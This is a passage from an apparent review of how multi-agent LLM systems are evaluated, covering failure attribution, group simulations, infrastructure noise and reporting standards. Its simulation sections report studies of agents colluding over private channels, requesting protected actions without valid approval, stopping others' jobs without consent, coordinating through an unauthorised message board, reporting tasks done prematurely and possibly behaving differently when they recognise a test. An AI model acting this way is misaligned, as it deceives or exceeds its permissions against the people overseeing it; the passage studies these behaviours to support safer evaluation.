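Their evidence supports one part of this conclusion, that a benchmark with one accepted answer will reject some reasonable ones. But the improvement may have other causes, because MP-Bench also used newer models, combined three answers from each and gave partial credit for rankings. Scoring the same answers by both methods would show how much of the improvement comes from accepting several causes of a failure. Disagreement between experts can also be error, since an expert reading a long log may overlook a step that the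 others noticed.

Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by inserting an error into a run themselves, so that they know where it is. CatchBench describes Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 such runs. Knowing the location makes scoring easier, but a judge that finds inserted errors may be worse at finding the ones agents make on their own.

Another approach is to record several facts about each failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has annotators note where an error entered, whether an agent saw evidence against it, who noticed it, and whether the response removed the damage. In the example above, they could record both the planner's omission and the reviewer's missed check without choosing between them. The developers could then fix whichever is easier.

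Sometimes no agent is responsible for a failure. Engineering Reliable Coding Agents lists graders that crash, time out or give inconsistent results among the possible causes. It recommends treating an automatic attribution as a proposal and having a person approve the final one, except for minor failures, where a tentative label is enough.

### Component signals and outcome-only grading

Gorinova and colleagues at Tessl, a vendor of tools for coding agents, argue that end-to-end scores give developers too little information. An agent can spend hours on one task and produce a single pass or fail. Finding the faulty part then takes a series of ablations, each of which needs more long runs.

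Component tests can be much more sensitive than end-to-end tests. A developer could give a reviewer agent 1,000 saved programs with known bugs and see clearly that a new prompt raises the share it catches from 70% to 76%. If that improvement helps the whole system solve only one more task in 100, an end-to-end test with a few runs would probably miss it.

The argument for grading only outcomes is that users care about the result, and agents may reach it in ways evaluators did not foresee. ADRA-Bank scores a plan by comparing it with an expert plan that follows one paper's structure, so a different but workable plan loses marks. The best model scored only 28% on planning, and it may have lost some marks for valid plans that differed from the experts' plans. Guo and colleagues chose this design because it makes results easier to diagnose and reproduce.

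Component scores can also encourage improvements that have no practical benefit. In one study in Zhang and Chang's review, a new method put the most relevant file first in 70% to 72% of cases, up from 50%. When five models then tried to locate the fault, their accuracy changed by between −2.8 and +2.2 points, with no significant difference. The models were already right more than 80% of the time, so there was little room for improvement, and the study did not test whether agents repaired more faults.

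Gorinova and colleagues accept that end-to-end scores reflect real use, but also want component scores. It is less clear which component scores to collect. In *Toward Architecture-Aware Evaluation Metrics for LLM Agents*, Souza and Machado (2026) propose linking each component to the behaviour it produces, and that behaviour to existing measures. They plan to test whether this identifies failures better than the usual success rates, but have no results yet.

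Evidence from component replacements favours using component tests and end-to-end tests for different decisions. Component tests and traces can suggest what to change, and an inexpensive component test can screen out changes that fail even when the component is tested alone. The decision to adopt a change should then be based on an end-to-end test that runs the new component with the other components it will work with in the real system.

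An exception is a component whose behaviour matters in its own right. Zhang and Chang describe a rule that lets an agent stop only when it has evidence that the task is complete. Premature stops without such evidence fell from 40 of 66 cases to none. Completed tasks rose only from 92 to 97 of 132, and the interval for the increase ran from zero to 9.1 percentage points. For a firm whose customers act on an agent's report that a job is done, the drop in premature stops could justify the rule even if the rise in completed tasks is due to chance.

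## Simulations of behaviour that arises between agents

Component tests can also miss behaviour that appears only when agents interact. Each agent in a team might refuse an unsafe action when working alone, yet the team might carry it out because every agent relies on another to check it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore advises organisations to test for such effects even when every agent has passed its own safety evaluation. Researchers usually run these tests in simulations, where real agents work in an artificial environment and a failure harms nobody.

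### The same decision alone and in a group

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, had agents built on Llama 3.1 8B act as security monitors that could dismiss an alert or escalate it to a person. Two of the alerts differed only in whether a minor log record was missing or had arrived late. A single agent dismissed them with probabilities of 0.388 and 0.345, a gap of 0.043. In groups of 12, agents met repeatedly in pairs and remembered their last five meetings. The gap grew to 0.28 and reversed, so the group more often dismissed the alert that a single agent dismissed less often.

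The prompt awarded points for matching a partner's choice, so this experiment does not show that agents conform without a reward. The small gap for a lone agent nearly vanished when the prompt listed dismissal first. Decisions on alerts with clear evidence changed little in the group. The result therefore applies to borderline decisions, where a slight leaning can grow as agents respond to one another.

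Observing a group of agents made its behaviour easier to predict. Magistrali and Shani used records of ordinary interaction among 12 agents to forecast the dismissal rate after replacing two, four or five of them with agents that always chose dismissal. All three forecasts were within one percentage point of the actual rate. The rates ranged only from 61% to 68%, so a constant guess of 65% would also have been fairly close. But a forecast based on a lone agent's responses was 18 points too high even for the group with no replacements.

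### Conformity

An agent may follow its peers because their answers are useful evidence, or because agreement avoids conflict. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) calls these informational and normative conformity. Informational conformity can be sensible if the peers are usually right.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on nine sets of questions. They showed each model seven peers giving the same wrong answer and measured how often it switched from its own answer to the peers' answer. In some conditions, they labelled the peers as members of the model's own group or of another group, such as humans, a different model family or an arbitrary "Group Green".

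| Peers | Model adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Seven wrong, no group labels | 13.3% |
| Seven wrong, from the model's own group | 16.7% |
| Seven wrong, from another group | 7.6% |
| Seven wrong from its own group, one right from another | 21.4% |
| Seven wrong, no labels, model reasons in writing first | 6.7% |

In the fourth row, a correct dissenter from another group made conformity worse, which matters for anyone who adds a dissenting agent as a safeguard. Written reasoning removed that effect and most of the others. However, Soffer and colleagues cite work by Qu, Fu and Hu in which written reasoning also made models less willing to accept a correct consensus. A conformity test therefore also needs trials with correct peers, to distinguish careful agents from stubborn ones.

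The peers' answers came from a script, so the experiment measures how easily one agent yields. To see what happens to a whole group over several rounds, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a simple model as part of PACE, the framework for equal-cost comparisons. If p is the share of agents that are right, a is the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in a round, and b is the chance that a right agent becomes wrong, then

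p after the round = p + (1 − p) × a − p × b

Suppose a is 0.3 and b is 0.1. In a group that starts at 85%, corrections add 0.15 × 0.3, or 4.5 points, and new errors remove 0.85 × 0.1, or 8.5 points. Accuracy falls to 81%, and a second round lowers it to 78.6%. A group that starts at 60% rises to 66%. Both move towards the level at which gains and losses balance:

a / (a + b) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 75%

Each agent is three times as likely to correct an error as to make one. Discussion still harms the better group because that group has more right answers that can become wrong.

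The model assumes that a and b stay constant, however many peers are right. This assumption can be badly wrong for real agents. In the Hidden Profile test, which divided the evidence among five agents, an agent whose four peers shared its wrong answer abandoned that answer only 4.4% of the time. When irrelevant messages replaced the peers' real ones, it abandoned the answer 63% of the time. Choi and colleagues' model of debate, in which the chance of switching depends on the peers' answers, predicts no average change. The 75% threshold is therefore best read as a summary of one system on one set of tasks.

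Agents also change their answers by chance. To estimate how much of a and b comes from discussion, researchers need a control in which the agents answer a second time without reading any messages.

Conformity can have another effect that average accuracy does not show. On the MMLU-Pro questions, where debate and voting had similar accuracy, all five debating agents agreed on a wrong answer 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. A person who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability would be misled far more often after a debate.

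### Spreading errors and shared blind spots

An error can spread between agents even if none of them tries to persuade another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give an invented example in which a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. A purchasing agent then orders materials for the larger figure, a planning agent reorganises the factory, and a logistics agent books the trucks. To test for such failures, they suggest inserting the misreading into an isolated copy of the system and measuring what it would cost the company.

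Messages can also change as agents pass them along. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a claim such as "the expense is approved" passes through several agents to one that can request a payment. The researchers ran each task in two versions, one where the claim was true and one where it was false, and the last agent saw nothing that distinguished the two versions.

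When the final message stayed the same, none of 27 comparisons between message routes reached the researchers' 10-percentage-point threshold for a large effect. When the relaying agents could rewrite the message, the route mattered for some models. On 30 tasks, GPT-5.4 acted on false claims 33 percentage points less often with one route than with another, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 17 points less often. Llama 4 Maverick acted on them 7 points more often, and Nemotron 3 Super showed no difference. A simulation that passes on fixed messages would miss these differences, but one that allows rewriting cannot separate the effect of the route from that of the wording.

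Agents can also fail together without communicating. If five fraud detectors each miss 10% of frauds independently, all five will miss the same fraud about once in 100,000 frauds. If they run on the same model and share its weaknesses, all five may miss the same 10%. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse, and note that different models may still share some weaknesses because they share training data.

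### Authority and responsibility

Zhu and Chen's group also distinguished what an agent requests from what the system does. In 48 tasks, a tool would carry out a protected action only with valid proof of approval. Given invalid proof, Nemotron requested the action in 52.1% of trials and Llama in 54.2%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude. The tool blocked all of these requests, as its design guaranteed.

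All four models would get the same safety rating if a test recorded only completed actions, and that rating would hold only while the tool checked every request. Recording only requests would leave out the fact that the safeguard worked. When both are reported, a developer can see how much the system depends on the tool.

The tool can check whether a claim has been approved but not whether it is true. One compromised signer can therefore authorise a false claim if the policy requires one signature, and two can if it requires two of three. In a further experiment, Llama never acted on a false claim when there were too few compromised signers to authorise it, and always did when there were enough. This demonstrates the mechanism but provides little evidence about models in general, because Zhu, Chen and colleagues included only models that had behaved as expected in a pilot, and only Llama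 qualified.

Agents may also fail because none of them takes charge. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), four to 16 agents each served a different researcher and shared a computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. The score was the value of the finished work as a share of the maximum possible value.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serving everyone | 64% | 32% |
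| One agent per person, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per person, without messages | 7% | 2% |

Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once, compared with 10% in teams of 16, although the scenarios also differed between team sizes.

Adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value raised the scores of teams of four and eight above the single agent's. This change added both a role and an instruction, so the lead's authority may not fully explain the gain. In a related test, agents shared a queue for merging software changes before a deadline. Opus 5 teams that knew the priority order did about as well without a lead as with one.

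### Collusion

Agents collude when some of them coordinate for their own benefit against the purpose of the whole system. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on cooperative tasks such as assigning software work. In the control condition, all the agents used one public channel. In the test condition, two of them also had a private channel but no instruction to misuse it. In a third condition, the pair were told to maximise their own joint reward.

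The researchers measured actions through regret, which is how much more an agent could have gained by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed fixed:

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair

A judging model separately rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

When the pair had only a private channel, its advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models. If the channel had no effect, about half the models would still show a rise by chance, and 11 or more would do so in about a third of such experiments. When the pair was instructed to collude, its advantage rose in 15 models, and chance alone would produce 15 or more only about 1% of the time. These results are good evidence that agents can collude on request, but weak evidence that they do so unprompted.

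The private channel also gave the pair extra capacity to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effect of this from the effect of secrecy. A second channel open to everyone would be a useful control.

Agents' messages and actions often disagreed. Without the instruction, only two models' message ratings rose by a point or more, while 11 models' actions shifted. Other agents planned in their messages to collude and then chose ordinary actions. A test that covers only the conversation can therefore raise false alarms and miss real harm.

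### Controls for a group-level test

Comparing a single agent with a group can hide the causes of the group's errors. Suppose five monitors review 100 dangerous alerts, and each working alone wrongly dismisses 10. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would dismiss about one. Suppose the vote actually dismisses eight without discussion and 20 after discussion. The rise from one to eight comes from shared blind spots, and the rise from eight to 20 comes from discussion. Comparing a single monitor with the final group would show only the rise from 10 to 20.

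| Control | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| The same agents tested alone | Individual weaknesses from effects of the group |
| The group without communication | Shared blind spots from the effects of messages |
| Irrelevant messages of similar length | The content of messages from the effect of extra text |
| Different models, labels and group sizes | General behaviour from effects of one particular mix |
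| One agent with everyone's information | Difficulty of the task from the cost of dividing it |

Agents may still communicate without a message channel. In another environment in *Worse Together*, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic and could all read shared patient notes. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without direct messages and 69.5% with them. Researchers who want a group that cannot communicate also have to separate such shared records.

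A simulated attack needs a matching run without the attack. Magistrali and Shani tested whether agents resist bad influence better when they can read one another's reasons. Six agents that always chose to dismiss alerts had less effect on groups that read real reasons than on groups that read random words of the same length. But the groups that read real reasons dismissed more alerts before the attack. They also reached sustained dismissal an average of 39 rounds sooner, where sustained dismissal means that at least three quarters of the honest agents chose to dismiss. Measuring only the change caused by the attack would have made sharing reasons look like a successful safeguard.

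The outcome should describe both the group's result, such as whether anyone escalated the dangerous alert or how much of the shared work got done, and how the agents reached it. In the computing-budget test, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so using the group score alone would reward it.

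The group is also the unit to count. Decisions by 12 agents that influence one another are not 12 independent results. If the correlation between any two of them is 0.5, they carry as much information as

12 / (1 + 11 × 0.5) = 1.8

independent decisions. Ten runs then provide the equivalent of about 18 decisions instead of 120, and a researcher who counted all 120 would report far too narrow an interval.

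### Staged testing

Reid and colleagues propose four stages of testing for organisations that control all the agents in a system, with more exposure to real consequences at each stage:

1. Simple simulations look for early signs of trouble, such as poor coordination or conflict over resources.
2. Sandboxed tests run the system under realistic constraints but in full isolation.
3. A pilot puts the system to real use on a small scale, with extra safeguards and human supervision.
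4. Full deployment continues with monitoring for known failures and ways to discover new ones.

If a stage contradicts an earlier one, the organisation should find out why before it continues. For simulations, Reid and colleagues recommend repeated runs, slightly reworded prompts, and deliberate disturbances such as a broken tool or a malfunctioning agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the test should use all the agents in the configuration to be deployed and let them interact for several rounds, because some failures take time to develop. The configuration includes the framework, which affected how well agents resisted attacks in Emde and colleagues' experiment.

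A successful pilot can still give false confidence. Its supervisors may catch coordination failures that will go unnoticed once there are fewer people watching.

Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the gap between simulation and use. With a factor of five, a rate of 2% becomes a planning estimate of 10%. They advise a larger factor for complex settings but give no way to calculate it, so the estimate depends on a judgement about how cautious to be. When a simulation produces no failures, multiplying the observed rate gives zero, even though the true rate in the simulation could be as high as 3% after 100 clean runs. Applying the factor of five to that upper limit gives 15%.

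### Frequency and realism

A simulated failure rate usually answers a narrower question than how often a system will fail in use:

failure rate in use = chance that the situation arises × chance of failure when it does

Simulations mostly measure how often agents fail in a given situation, rather than how often that situation arises in use. Paliskara and colleagues built every scenario so that the agents could not satisfy everyone, and Soffer and colleagues made all seven peers wrong. If agents fail in 30% of such situations, the failure occurs in 0.03% of tasks when the situation arises once in 1,000 tasks, and in 3% when it arises once in 10. Zhu, Chen and colleagues state that their artificial tasks do not show how often the failures occur in deployed systems.

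Real incidents can show that a type of behaviour occurs outside designed tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined a security incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. One incident is not enough to estimate how often such behaviour occurs, because a rate also requires the number of comparable deployments in which it did not occur.

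Agents may also act differently when a scene looks artificial. A model that recognises a safety test might behave more carefully than it would at work, or it might treat the scene as a game and take risks it would otherwise avoid, so the test could understate or overstate the risk. Nakamura and colleagues did not measure whether their models recognised the test, but they tried to reduce the problem by modelling real kinds of work and letting events unfold through interaction instead of using a fixed set of questions.

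More detail does not automatically solve this. Reid and colleagues warn that an elaborate simulation can look realistic in general but still be hard to match to any particular workplace. A partial check is to run the same conflict in a minimal simulation and in one built from an organisation's real records and tools. If the failure rates differ, the minimal simulation is a poor guide to that organisation. If they agree, the result is more credible, though the agents may have recognised both simulations as tests.

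## Repeating an evaluation on other machines and newer versions

Simulations and benchmarks alike run on particular machines, with whatever software versions are current at the time. Suppose one laboratory finds that the invented team of three agents beats a single agent by 62 tasks to 58. Other people can check the result in several ways:

- Repeating the test means running the same configuration again on the same machines and software. If the lead disappears, it was probably due to chance.
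- Reproducing the test means that another laboratory runs the same configuration on its own machines, working from the published record. If the lead survives repeats but disappears elsewhere, something missing from the record probably affected the score.
- Confirming the conclusion means testing whether a team still beats a single agent with new models or another framework. The scores will change, and only the lead has to survive. If it doesn't, the original result may be correct but apply to fewer systems than people assumed.

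Papers use these words inconsistently. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation reproducible if its records are good enough for others to reproduce it. That is a useful standard for records, but an evaluation can meet it even if nobody has tried to reproduce it.

Attempts to reproduce machine-learning results often fail. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, cite a long-running effort that reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers without using the original code. They also asked AI agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 papers. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers that had released code, data and a trained model. The agents' own mistakes caused most of the failures, so the 41% reflects the agents' ability more than the papers' reproducibility.

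### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and that infrastructure errors ended as many as 6% of its tasks.

Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processor time, and the benchmark recommends how much of each a task should get. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but killed any container that exceeded it, even briefly. The leaderboard used a service that lets containers exceed it for short periods.

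Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amount to no limit. The Claude model, harness and tasks stayed the same.

| Resource ceiling | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
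| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

When Anthropic gave containers up to three times the recommended computing resources, errors fell by almost two thirds, but it could not distinguish the change in score from chance. Most of the agents whose containers crashed had not been on track to reach a correct solution.

With no limit, errors were another 1.6 points lower than at that setting, but the score was almost 4 points higher. Fewer crashes can explain less than half of that increase. The extra resources also let agents use methods that need them, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

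A memory limit can therefore favour some models over others. When the task is to fit a Bayesian network, some models start by installing the usual Python data science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs much less memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Assuming the within-task variance of 0.11 used earlier, the standard error of this difference would be about 1 point, so chance could explain much of it, although the score did rise with each increase in memory.

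A shared resource limit could affect teams more than single agents, though Anthropic did not test teams. Suppose a container has 4 GB of memory and a test suite needs 2 GB. A single agent that runs one suite at a time stays within the limit, while three agents that run theirs at once need 6 GB and crash. Raising the limit for the team would prevent the crashes but give the team more memory than the single agent, and an equal-cost comparison should report that difference.

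### A guaranteed allocation and a separate ceiling

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify two amounts of memory for each task: a guaranteed allocation, which the system reserves for the task's container, and a ceiling, at which the system kills the container. A task might have 2 GB guaranteed and a 6 GB ceiling. The gap allows brief spikes in memory use, while the ceiling still prevents agents from gaining an advantage by using a lot of memory.

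To choose the ceiling, developers run the benchmark at both amounts and check that the scores differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the recommended amount met this condition. Other benchmarks may need a different multiple, so developers should report the one they used.

With few runs, this test is so noisy that almost any ceiling will pass. A two-point rise with a p-value of 0.40 implies a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the true effect of the higher ceiling could be anywhere from about −3 to +7 points. Narrowing that interval to ±2 points would take about 24 runs at each setting, assuming 89 tasks and a within-task variance of 0.11. Developers should decide how large an effect they can accept, then do enough runs to rule out a larger one.

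Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because its model service was slower when busy, but it did not measure this. It recommends running tests at several times of day and on several days. Developers comparing a team of agents with a single agent can also alternate runs of the two, so that slow periods affect both. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until evaluators document and match their resource settings.

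### Inference software

Inference software loads a trained model and runs it to generate tokens. People who run open-weight models themselves can choose from many such programs, including vLLM, llama.cpp and Ollama. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested whether this choice affects benchmark scores. They ran five models on four benchmarks with five of these programs and a reference program, Hugging Face's transformers. They kept the model weights, prompts and graphics processor the same and set the temperature to 0 in every run.

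The largest gap was 16.6 points, for a small DeepSeek reasoning model that solved 78.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama. Across the 20 pairings of model and benchmark, the median difference between the best and worst program was 3.3 points.

Pape and colleagues traced the largest gaps to default settings. Ollama added an extra marker at the start of the text, even when the researchers configured it to leave the prompt unchanged. Removing the marker raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 7.4 points. Ollama also penalised tokens that had already appeared, which can disrupt calculations that repeat the same numbers. Turning off the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points. These gains add up to more than the original gap, so they probably overlap.

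Correcting the defaults left some differences. The programs also round numbers and reuse earlier calculations in different ways, and none of these techniques consistently raised or lowered scores. The model ranking matched the reference ranking in 19 of 20 pairings of program and benchmark. In the exception, two models swapped places on a set of 198 science questions, with the new leader ahead by one question.

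Two runs with similar scores can also differ in their answers to individual questions. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model gave different final answers to 27% of the questions when run with Ollama instead of the reference program, though the gap in accuracy was 16.6 points.

*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) ran three models on six benchmarks, using each of five inference programs. It attributes roughly 39% of the variability under default settings to the inference program, and the rest to random sampling and each program's default generation settings. Like the ratio of harness to model variance, this percentage depends on which programs and models the researchers chose.

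Both studies tested models on separate questions rather than agents on long tasks. An agent calls its model many times, so small differences have more chances to change what it does, but they could also cancel out. Pape and colleagues recommend that leaderboards run models with both a reference program and a fast one and publish the difference.

### Models, frameworks, websites and judges that change

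Laboratories can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but the provider controls a hosted model and may switch an existing model name to a newer version. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) point out in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* that two papers written months apart may have tested different models under the name gpt-4o. Using a fixed version name helps until the provider retires that version, after which nobody outside the company can repeat the test. Some services also route each request to one of several providers, so Pape and colleagues advise recording which provider answered.

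The agent's own software can change too. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their study after finding two reported scores on SWE-bench Verified that differed by about ten points for nominally the same model. One test had used the official agent loop and the other a custom one. The official loop's version tag had since moved to different code, so the researchers could not easily tell which version the first test had used.

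A framework update may change the number of retries or the wording of a prompt even if the developer's own code stays the same, so a record of the configuration is incomplete without the framework's version. Container image tags can also be reassigned to different images. A digest, a fingerprint calculated from the image's contents, identifies one exact image.

Live websites cause a similar problem, as the audit of OSWorld's browser tasks found. A saved copy of each site prevents this, but the test then measures how agents handle an older version of the web.

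Judging models and simulated users need fixed versions for the same reason. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a study in which models compared AI-written research papers with human-written originals. The share judged comparable ranged from 13.64% to 81.82% depending on the judging model. In AppWorld-UL, one agent's score also depended on which model played the user. Both examples compare different models, so an update to one model might have a smaller effect.

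New models also make it harder to confirm a conclusion, because developers often write prompts and error handling around a particular model's weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues cite a harness tuned for one model that scored lower with another. If a team of agents no longer outperforms a single agent when both use a new model, the reason may be that the team's instructions are out of date. A fair test would allow the same amount of retuning for the team and the single agent, using tasks that don't count towards the final score.

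### Running an old system again as a reference

Developers can measure the effect of such changes by running an old system alongside the new one. In an invented example, the old system scored 60 in March. By September the company has a new system, which scores 63, and the gain appears to be 3 points. But when the developers run the old system again in September, it scores only 55. Under September's conditions, the new system is 8 points better:

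63 − 60 = (63 − 55) + (55 − 60) = 8 − 5 = 3

The 5-point fall in the old system's score hid most of the improvement. A rise could have hidden a decline. If the old system had scored 64 in September, the new one would have been a point worse, even though it beat the March score.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations. Any claim of progress from one model to the next requires running both on the same version of the evaluations under the same conditions.

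Chance affects a reference run as much as any other run. With 100 tasks and the standard deviation of 3.3 points used earlier, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 4.7 points. The 8-point gain would have an interval from about −1 to 17, and the 5-point fall could easily be due to chance. Running each system five times in September would narrow the interval for an 8-point gain to about 4 to 12.

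The 8 points also include any harm the changes did specifically to the old system. Suppose a website moved a button, and the old system's instructions still describe the old position. The resulting failures are a real disadvantage for a customer choosing a system in September, but they are weak evidence that the new system has a better design. If the developers saved the March environment, they can run the new system there too. If it scored 64 there, the gain would be 4 points under the old conditions, compared with 8 under the new ones.

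The reference has to stay the same for this to work. An old system that uses a hosted model may change without its developers' knowledge, so an open-weight model with saved weights and inference software is a safer reference, even if it is weaker. It should still solve a fair share of the tasks, because if it fails them all, its score cannot drop when the test becomes harder.

When a provider announces that it will retire a model used as a reference, developers can choose a replacement and run both several times before the old one becomes unavailable. If the replacement scores 4 points more than the old reference, and a later system scores 6 more than the replacement, the estimated gain over the old reference is 10 points. Each comparison adds random error, so estimates that combine many comparisons need more runs.

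### What papers disclose

Other laboratories can reproduce a test only if they know how the original researchers ran it. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi examined eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older tests of models without tools. They scored each paper and its public code on five fields, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none.

| Field | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
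|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Counts of each kind of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers identified its environment by digest, and none received any credit for reporting cost. AgentBench, which scored highest at 0.70, reported the approximate number of model calls but not the tokens or money they used.

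Leaving out the harness field, which the older tests don't have, reduces the agent average slightly, from 0.38 to 0.36, although Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that including it lowers the average. Most of the gap with the older tests comes from cost and from the description of the benchmark.

The sample is small and one person did the scoring, so another auditor might mark several items differently. The sampled papers introduced benchmarks, and later reports of agents' results may describe their harnesses better. A low score means details are missing from the public record, not that the researchers did poor work.

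A larger survey found similar gaps for inference software. Pape and colleagues used a language model to search more than 35,000 conference papers from 2023 to 2025, and identified 9,018 whose researchers ran open-weight models themselves. Of the 2,257 papers without released code, only 36% named the inference software. Released code does not always provide this information either. Of 6,098 GitHub repositories, 63% listed the software their code needs, and even those lists may omit exact versions.

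Papers often leave out computing needs too. Salunkhe and colleagues found an estimate of the necessary computing time in only 20 of the 100 papers they examined.

### The Harness Card, other checklists and official guidance

Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent result come with a Harness Card, a short form that describes seven parts of the harness:

- Execution covers the environment, access to files and networks, and limits on time and steps.
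- Tools covers which tools the agent has, how the harness describes them and how it reports errors.
- Context covers how much history the model receives, and how the harness shortens or searches it.
- Scheduling covers the agent loop, retries, stopping rules and delegation.
- Observability covers which logs and traces the researchers keep.
- Verification covers output checks, tests and self-checks.
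- Governance covers permissions and any points where a person must approve an action.

The card is detailed enough to show, for example, that one agent retried failed tools and another did not. Delegation is its only field specific to multi-agent systems, so two teams that route messages differently could have almost identical cards. It also lacks fields for cost, the date of the run and the versions of the model and grader.

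Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's checklist includes those items but describes the harness more briefly. The checklist is a structured file that a program can check for missing fields. They also wrote patches of about 30 lines each that make two existing harnesses save the file after every run, which removes much of the work.

Pape and colleagues base their reporting requirements on what researchers can control. People who run a model themselves should report the inference program, its version and settings, the exact model file, and the hardware. Users of a hosted model should report the provider, model name, date, request settings, and any version code the service returns. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, described earlier, complements these run records because it mostly concerns whether a benchmark is sound.

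Official guidance concentrates on how to plan and conduct an evaluation. NIST's draft guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, published in January 2026, covers agent systems as well as language models and has a section on analysing and reporting results. In separate advice on cheating, NIST recommends standard rules for each benchmark about what agents may do, because web access, for example, changes what a benchmark tests.

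*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guide advises evaluators to grade every system the same way, but allows them to adapt prompts when measuring the best each model can do. If they adjust the test along the way, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The guide does not cover agent tests, but says that many of its practices apply to them.

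Newer NIST drafts address other kinds of evaluation. ANSI (2026), which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, describes an August draft with a four-stage method for building custom evaluations, including evaluations of agents. NIST's November draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers uplift, or how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task.

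### A minimum record for a multi-agent test

Together, the three checklists cover most of what is needed for a team of agents, but none is sufficient alone. The record below combines them and adds the connections between agents.

| Part of the test | What to record |
|---|---|
| Claim | The systems compared, the main measure and the planned number of runs, all fixed in advance |
| Tasks | The benchmark version, the tasks used, and any omissions with reasons |
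| Each agent | Its role, full prompt, tools, permissions, exact model version and sampling settings |
| Model service | The provider, or the inference software and hardware |
| Connections | Who can message whom, what each agent sees, shared files or memory, the order of work, and who can end the run |
| Harness | Code and framework versions, with default settings written out |
| Environment | The image digest, guaranteed resources, ceilings, time limits and network access |
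| Grader and simulated users | Code versions, model versions and prompts |
| Cost | Limits for each agent and for the team, tokens by type, tool calls, prices and elapsed time |
| Runs | Dates, results for every task in every run, crashes, and the rule for repeating or excluding a run |

The record should specify whether each limit applies per agent or to the whole team. For a team of three agents, "50 steps" could allow 150 steps in total or only 50.

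The rule for crashes matters because developers may treat their own system more generously. If six of the team's 100 tasks crash and the developers rerun only those six, three successes would add three points to the team's score. A single agent whose crashes count as failures gets no reruns. Those points would make up most of the hypothetical team's four-point lead.

Results for each task let other people make the paired comparisons described earlier, which they can't do with only an average score. The record should include the actual values of default settings, because a later reader may install a version with different defaults.

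Some of this information may be confidential, such as a company's prompts or a benchmark's private tasks. The owner can publish a cryptographic hash of the files and give an outside auditor access to them. Readers can then tell whether two tests used the same files, although they cannot reproduce either test themselves.

### What stored traces can replace

Stored traces let researchers answer some questions without rerunning the agents. In the invented example, the developers could apply September's grader to the outputs saved in March. If the score is still 60, the grader does not explain the fall to 55. If the score drops to 55, the grader probably explains most of the fall. This works only if the developers saved everything the grader needs, such as the final files or database, because the messages alone may not show what the agents changed.

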